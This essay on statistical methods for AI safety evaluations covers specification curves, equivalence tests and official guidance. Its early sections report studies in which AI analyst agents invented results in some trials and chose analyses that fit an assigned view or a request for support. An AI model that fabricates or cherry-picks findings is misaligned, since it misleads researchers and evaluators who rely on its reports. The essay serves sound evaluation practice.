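In three 2026 studies, researchers used AI agents to generate the analyses. The agents wrote and ran their own code, and other AI systems screened the work for serious errors. None of the studies concerned safety scores, but an evaluator could use the same tools to draw up a list of specifications.

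*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* gave agents built on four models a hypothesis to test and told them which quantity to estimate. The agents analysed the data on red cards and programming tasks, as well as an American survey on television news and political views. Some agents received neutral instructions. Others were told that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible, or were asked to look for analyses that supported it. In the most extreme version of that request, they were asked to do this by searching for significant results.

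An AI auditor read the full record of each run, partly because some agents in early trials had invented their results. It rejected 21% to 23% of the runs from agents that were given neutral instructions or told that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible, and more than half of those from agents that were looking for support. Depending on the data set, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the most extreme instructions than when agents were told that the hypothesis was implausible. Removing the rejected runs narrowed this gap but didn't close it. Telling agents only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a modest difference.

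In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found a clearer effect of beliefs alone. Their agents studied four disputed questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. For each question, 20 agents received a short statement of one view and 20 received a statement of the opposing view. All were told to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, saw all the results, and then chose one of the 100 models to report. Beliefs may have mattered more here because the agents could try many models before choosing one.

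On immigration, the two groups started with nearly identical results, which diverged over successive rounds. Pro-immigration agents more often measured immigration by the number of new arrivals, which tended to give positive estimates. Anti-immigration agents more often used the number of immigrants already living in a country, which tended to give negative ones. The agents then widened the gap by choosing final models that suited their assigned view. The average gap was 72% as large as that between human research teams with opposing views who had analysed the same data. When the researchers shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, removing any real connection with attitudes, a smaller gap remained.

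To map the possible analyses, Miao and colleagues added agents with no assigned view and collected every specification the agents had tried on this question. Of more than 6,000 specifications, 4,392 passed the screening, and 71% of these gave a negative estimate. That percentage depends on what the agents chose to try, and it would probably have been lower if more of them had counted new arrivals.

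*When AI Analysts Disagree* separates listing the options from judging them. For each of the ten published papers, one agent listed the options, and another rated them before anyone had calculated an estimate. A third agent ran the chosen combinations, and a fourth checked the code. The share of specifications that kept both the direction and the significance of the published result ranged from 0% to 78%. The papers weren't a random sample, so these figures don't show how reliable published research is in general.

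| Study | What the AI systems screened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* | 4,946 complete runs | 3,303 passed (67%) |
| Miao and colleagues | 160 final reports, from summaries of the method | 137 passed (86%) |
| *When AI Analysts Disagree* | 1,857 options, before any results existed | 952 valid, 624 questionable, 281 invalid |

### Can the screening be trusted?

Miao and colleagues asked people with doctoral-level training in statistics to check 40 of their agents' reports, with three reviewers for each. At least two of the three passed 31 of the reports. The AI reviewer agreed with the majority on 28 of the 40, fewer than the 31 it would have matched by passing every report. The human reviewers didn't agree with each other much either, so it isn't clear that a better way to screen the reports was available.

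Even a perfect screen for major errors wouldn't solve the problem of selection. The reviewers saw a summary of one analysis and couldn't see that the agent had tried 99 others and preferred this one.

For the ten published papers, the researchers repeated the whole procedure with another company's model. The two models gave the same rating to 221 of 334 matching options and reached the same overall verdict on six papers. On one of the other four, none of the first model's specifications supported the published result, while 38% of the second's did. The models had chosen different significance tests, both defensible. On another, the figures were 10% and 46%, because the first model included a control for earlier trends in every specification and the second never proposed it.

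The objection about padded lists applies to agents too, and a missing option can matter just as much. In a pilot study for the same paper, 150 agents analysed stock market data, and all of them measured change over time by fitting a trend line. In an earlier study of similar questions, 58% of human teams had used relative changes instead. The wording of the instructions may explain part of this difference. Adding more agents of the same kind would probably not have produced the missing option.

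### Is an unusual result a suspicious one?

Miao and colleagues propose using a large set of agent analyses to judge a single published result. Their m-value is twice the share of agent analyses with results at least as extreme as the published one in the same direction. A value of 0.04 means that only 2% of the agent analyses gave a result that high, or that low. Of 897 analyses by human teams in the immigration study, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the teams had picked at random from the agents' set.

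The researchers consider this pattern consistent with selective reporting, but some of the human analyses could have given unusual results for legitimate reasons, since about a fifth used types of statistical model that no agent had tried. Even the best analysis can have a low m-value. In the simulation about inflammation, the correct specifications gave estimates of about 0.15, far from the median of 0.01, because most of the other 1,210 specifications were poor.

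Miao and colleagues suggest that the same approach could be used for evaluations of AI models, where results depend on the choice of benchmark and metric. An evaluator would first have to exclude the benchmarks and metrics that change the question being tested. Otherwise a correct report of a loss on one benchmark could look suspicious because the others show none.

### Where agents help

Agents can cheaply look for options that the evaluator overlooked. The audits in *When AI Analysts Disagree* cost a median of $56 per paper, whereas the study with 164 finance teams took about 27 years of work. In five of the ten papers, the agents found that a specific claim about the robustness or soundness of the analysis didn't hold in the paper's own data. Agents also record every analysis they try, which human researchers rarely do.

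For a safety evaluation, agents seem most useful before any results exist. Agents built on several companies' models could each propose options, and someone with no stake in the outcome could sort the options into the three types and give a reason for each decision. The evaluator would then register the list and run all of it with a fixed program, so that no agent could choose which results to report. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* also recommends publishing the exact prompts, because asking agents for evidence that a new model is safe could influence what they propose.

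## How can one report combine the two methods?

An evaluator can combine the two methods by drawing a specification curve and running an equivalence test on every estimate in it. The usual curve highlights statistically significant estimates, which is useful for showing that an effect exists. It can't show that equivalence is robust, because an evaluation with too few items will also produce a curve with no significant estimates.

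The running example has eight specifications and a margin of 2 pp. The table shows the verdicts at four sample sizes, with the same proportions each time.

| Items | Significant changes | Equivalent within 2 pp |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| 2,000 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| 4,000 | 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| 10,000 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

By the equivalence tests, the case for agreement is weakest with 1,000 items and strongest with 10,000, because each increase in sample size rules out large differences in more of the specifications. Looking only at the significant changes would suggest the reverse.

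### Drawing an equivalence curve

Simonsohn and colleagues designed their joint tests to detect an effect. The equivalence curve and the joint claims below are derived from the two methods and are not part of Simonsohn and colleagues' method.

The evaluator plots every difference in percentage points with its 90% interval, shades the band between -2 and +2 pp, and gives each specification one of three labels:

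- **Equivalent:** the whole interval lies inside the band.
- **Outside:** the whole interval lies beyond one edge of the band.
- **Inconclusive:** the interval crosses an edge.

With 2,000 items, the running example gives these results:

| Unfinished responses | Scored by | Equal weight per | Difference (pp) | 90% interval | p-value, ordinary test | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | LLM judge | topic | -1.75 | -3.3 to -0.2 | 0.06 | Inconclusive |
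| Unsafe | Program | topic | -1.25 | -2.8 to +0.3 | 0.20 | Inconclusive |
| Unsafe | LLM judge | item | -1.00 | -2.2 to +0.2 | 0.18 | Inconclusive |
| Unsafe | Program | item | -0.80 | -2.1 to +0.5 | 0.30 | Inconclusive |
| Left out | LLM judge | topic | -0.45 | -1.9 to +1.0 | 0.61 | Equivalent |
| Left out | Program | topic | +0.06 | -1.5 to +1.6 | 0.95 | Equivalent |
| Left out | LLM judge | item | +0.20 | -1.0 to +1.4 | 0.78 | Equivalent |
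| Left out | Program | item | +0.40 | -0.8 to +1.6 | 0.59 | Equivalent |

None of the eight differences is significant, but only four of the specifications are equivalent. An ordinary specification curve would show all eight as unmarked dots, so readers couldn't tell those four from the rest.

The plot should show the intervals as well as the labels, because a small change can move a specification from one label to another. The lower ends of the fourth and fifth intervals are -2.07 pp and -1.89 pp, so the two specifications get different labels although these values are less than 0.2 pp apart. Readers also shouldn't use 90% intervals to judge significance at the 5% level, because a test at that level corresponds to the 95% interval. For example, the first interval excludes zero, but the specification's p-value is 0.06.

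Testing more items will not necessarily show equivalence under every specification. If the first difference stayed at -1.75 pp, the evaluator would need about 74,000 items to show that this difference lies inside the margin.

### Three claims about the whole curve

The most demanding claim is that the conditions are equivalent in every specification. The evaluator can make it if all eight TOSTs pass at the usual 5% level, with no correction for running eight tests. If the true difference is 2 pp or more in even one specification, that specification's test has at most a 5% chance of passing by mistake, so the chance that all eight pass is also at most 5%. The limit would still be 5% with 1,728 specifications. This is the same intersection-union argument that allows TOST to run its two tests at 5% each.

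Berger (1982), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, applied the argument to products that have to meet several standards. The buyer tests each standard separately and accepts the product only if it passes every test. Berger showed that this rule can hold the buyer's risk of accepting a bad product at exactly the chosen level while keeping the producer's risk of having a good one rejected as low as possible. Berger and Hsu (1996), in *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets*, also discuss bioequivalence problems with more than one parameter.

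The drawback of requiring all eight tests to pass is low power. With 2,000 items and no true difference in any specification, the least precise test would pass only 33% of the time, so all eight would pass at most that often. Reaching 80% power takes about 4,000 items for that test alone and more for all eight together.

The evaluator has to register the list of specifications in advance, because leaving out an unfavourable one can help a developer make this claim. Adding near-copies can't help, because every added specification is another test to pass.

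The much weaker claim that the conditions are equivalent in at least one specification does need a correction. If the true difference were exactly -2 pp in all eight specifications, and the tests were independent, at least one would pass by mistake about 34% of the time. Overlap between the specifications lowers this figure, but not to 5% unless they are practically identical. The simplest correction multiplies the smallest TOST p-value by the number of specifications. In the example this gives 8 × 0.006 = 0.048, so the claim just passes at the 5% level. It is still of little use, since a developer who wants a favourable result needs only one analysis that provides it. The same correction applies when an evaluator claims equivalence only for the specifications that passed.

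A claim between these two is that the conditions are typically equivalent, meaning that the average or median estimate is inside the margin. The evaluator can't establish this by counting labels, because the specifications share most of their data. The evaluator can bootstrap whole items as before, keeping each item's topic and both scorers' marks together, but has to run all eight specifications on every sample and record the average of their estimates. The claim holds if the middle 90% of these averages lies inside the margin.

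The average of the eight estimates is -0.57 pp. If the program and the judge agree on nearly all the items that changed, the bootstrap should give an interval of about -1.8 to +0.7 pp, which is inside the margin. The next table applies all three claims to the full set and to two groups of four estimates, which differ in how they treat unfinished responses.

| Claim | Unfinished = unsafe | Unfinished left out | All eight |
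|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent in every specification | Not shown | Shown | Not shown |
| Equivalent on average | Not shown (-2.5 to +0.1 pp) | Shown (-1.2 to +1.3 pp) | Shown (-1.8 to +0.7 pp) |
| Equivalent in at least one specification | Not shown (p = 0.24) | Shown (p = 0.02) | Shown (p = 0.048) |

A report that claims typical equivalence should also give the full range of estimates, because an average can conceal one very bad result.

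### Why the shuffling test can't be used

The usual joint test uses a coin toss for each item. Its p-value measures how surprising the observed curve would be if the two conditions were equally safe.

Someone testing for equivalence hopes to show that the two models are equally safe, but the specification curve's significance test starts by assuming that they are. For the 2,000-item data, the test gives a p-value of about 0.49, which means only that the curve is compatible with no difference. A 40-item evaluation could easily give the same p-value. Simonsohn and colleagues' bootstrap for data without random assignment has the same limitation, because it also removes the effect before resampling.

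An equivalence test measures how surprising the data would be if condition B were less safe by 2 pp. With a continuous measure, such as a rating out of 100, an evaluator could add 2 points to every rating under B and then shuffle, assuming that B lowers every rating by the same amount. But each item in a safety benchmark is either safe or unsafe, so its mark can't move by 0.02. To lower the safety rate by 2 pp, the evaluator would have to choose 40 of the 2,000 items and mark them as newly unsafe. Choosing 40 weapons items would lower the topic-weighted estimates by 5 pp and the item-weighted ones by 2 pp, so no single choice is right for the whole curve.

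The bootstrap for the average avoids this problem because it doesn't simulate any particular hypothesis, and the evaluator can compare its interval with both edges of the margin.

### Separate verdicts before a pooled one

The average over all eight specifications passes in the table above, but it combines answers to two different questions. Under Del Giudice and Gangestad's classification, the two ways of treating unfinished responses belong on separate curves, and each curve should have its own conclusion.

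Topics need the same treatment. Results on the 400 weapons items are inconclusive under either scorer and either rule for unfinished responses, with 90% intervals reaching as low as -5.7 pp. The four specifications labelled equivalent show only that the average over both topics changed by less than 2 pp.

Changes in different models' scores can cancel out when averaged. On a benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, Gringras found that one scaffold lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 pp and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8 pp. These changes average +1.0 pp. With enough items, that average would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 2 pp, although both models' scores changed a great deal.

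A report on six models and four benchmarks should start with 24 verdicts, one for each model on each benchmark. The claim that all 24 are equivalent needs no correction for multiple tests, for the reason given earlier. An evaluator who wants to list which of the 24 are equivalent, with at most a 5% chance of any mistake in the list, can run each one-sided test at 0.05/24, or about 0.2%. With a discordance rate of 12%, each verdict needs about 5,160 items for 80% power, about twice the 2,570 needed without the correction.

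A pooled verdict can still be useful afterwards. A company that sends known shares of its traffic to each of the six models may want to know the overall change in unsafe responses, and the pooled score should then weight each model by its share. The company shouldn't use the result to approve any one model.

### What official guidance asks for

Drug regulators set the equivalence margin. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts two drugs as bioequivalent if the 90% interval for the ratio of their averages lies between 80% and 125%. In 2026, the US standards institute (NIST) and an international network of government bodies issued guidance on language models, but it is advisory, so evaluators who follow it still choose whether to declare a margin.

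NIST published its draft AI 800-2 in January 2026, and *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on it until March. The draft offers voluntary practices for technical staff who test AI systems. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes several parts that bear on equivalence claims. The draft asks evaluators to consider reporting item-level results beside the totals, and it describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. It also discusses sensitivity analyses and warns that the statistics may not account for factors such as prompt format. The Princeton researchers also want several runs of each task, tests with reworded prompts, and reports of the worst outcomes as well as the averages.

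A statistical companion, AI 800-3, followed in February. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes it, distinguishes accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The interval for the wider population is larger, so two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second, and equivalence is easier to show on the first. A report that claims equivalence should therefore state which measure it used.

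NIST also recommends that evaluators state their statistical model and its assumptions. It compares simple averages with a kind of regression that estimates each question's difficulty. The two methods gave similar estimates of accuracy on the wider population, but the regression gave narrower intervals. The choice of method could therefore change a label from inconclusive to equivalent on an equivalence curve, so it belongs among the analytic choices, even though it would hardly move the point estimates on an ordinary specification curve.

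NAAIMES, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Its guide for outside evaluators, *Best Practice* (2026), recommends reporting intervals or standard errors, calculating the number of items from a power analysis where possible, and keeping full logs, including those of any LLM judge. It also recommends checking automated scoring against human judgements, and lets evaluators decide whether to use several judges. Its recommendations don't include an equivalence margin or a set of alternative analyses. The guide mainly concerns tests of what models can do. It excludes tests of how models tend to behave, which would cover many safety benchmarks, and doesn't address how to interpret results.

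NAAIMES advises evaluators who adjust prompts or settings to do so on one part of the benchmark and report results on a separate part, typically 20% to 30% of the items. This prevents them from fitting the prompts to the test, but it also makes equivalence harder to show because fewer items remain for the final comparison. A benchmark with 1,000 items would leave at most 300, which give 80% power only for a margin of at least about 5.9 pp, assuming 12% discordance and no true difference. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of items usually matters more.

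The guide also treats preregistration as best practice, including approval of draft reports before the evaluators begin work with the model. An evaluator who planned an equivalence curve could write the results paragraph in that draft, leaving blanks for the numbers. According to a footnote, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to be demonstrably reproducible and valid, both as tests and as predictions of what happens in real use.

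Developers seem to fall well short of this, though the evidence is narrow. Singh's audit found no declared margins, but it covered only compressed models, so it can't show what developers do in the system cards that describe safety tests of new models. Gringras calls preregistration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation".

### A sample report

For the 2,000-item example, a results paragraph could read:

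> We compared the model's safety score with a new system prompt (B) and without it (A) on 2,000 items, of which 400 were about weapons. Before generating any responses, we registered a margin of 2 pp in either direction and two sets of four analyses. There were 24 unfinished responses under B and none under A. When we leave those items out, the estimated difference ranges from -0.45 to +0.40 pp, and the conditions are equivalent in all four analyses. In each, we can exclude differences of 1.9 pp or more. When we count unfinished responses as unsafe, the score falls by 0.80 to 1.75 pp, and all four analyses are inconclusive, with 90% intervals reaching -3.3 pp. In our main analysis, which uses the scoring program, counts unfinished responses as unsafe and weights items equally, 6.4% of items got worse and 5.6% got better. Every analysis of the weapons items alone is inconclusive, with intervals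 reaching -5.7 pp. We therefore claim equivalence only for the average score over finished responses.

A developer could have accurately described the same data as "no significant difference in any of eight analyses", but that description would leave out the information a reader needs to judge whether the prompt is safe to use.

Singh's five-line standard covers a single comparison. For a whole curve, the evaluator should register:

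- the margin for each question, the reason for it, and whether the test is one-sided or two-sided;
- every specification, grouped by the question it answers;
- the claim they hope to make about each group (equivalent in every specification, on average, or in at least one);
- the number of items, calculated for the least precise specification;
- the models, benchmarks and topics that will get their own verdicts, and a separate limit for severe failures.

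Afterwards, the evaluator should release:

- a table with one row per item, giving its topic, every scorer's mark under each condition, and whether the response was finished;
- the code that turns this table into the curve, so that readers can change the margin or drop a specification they reject;
- the dated plan, with a list of any departures from it.
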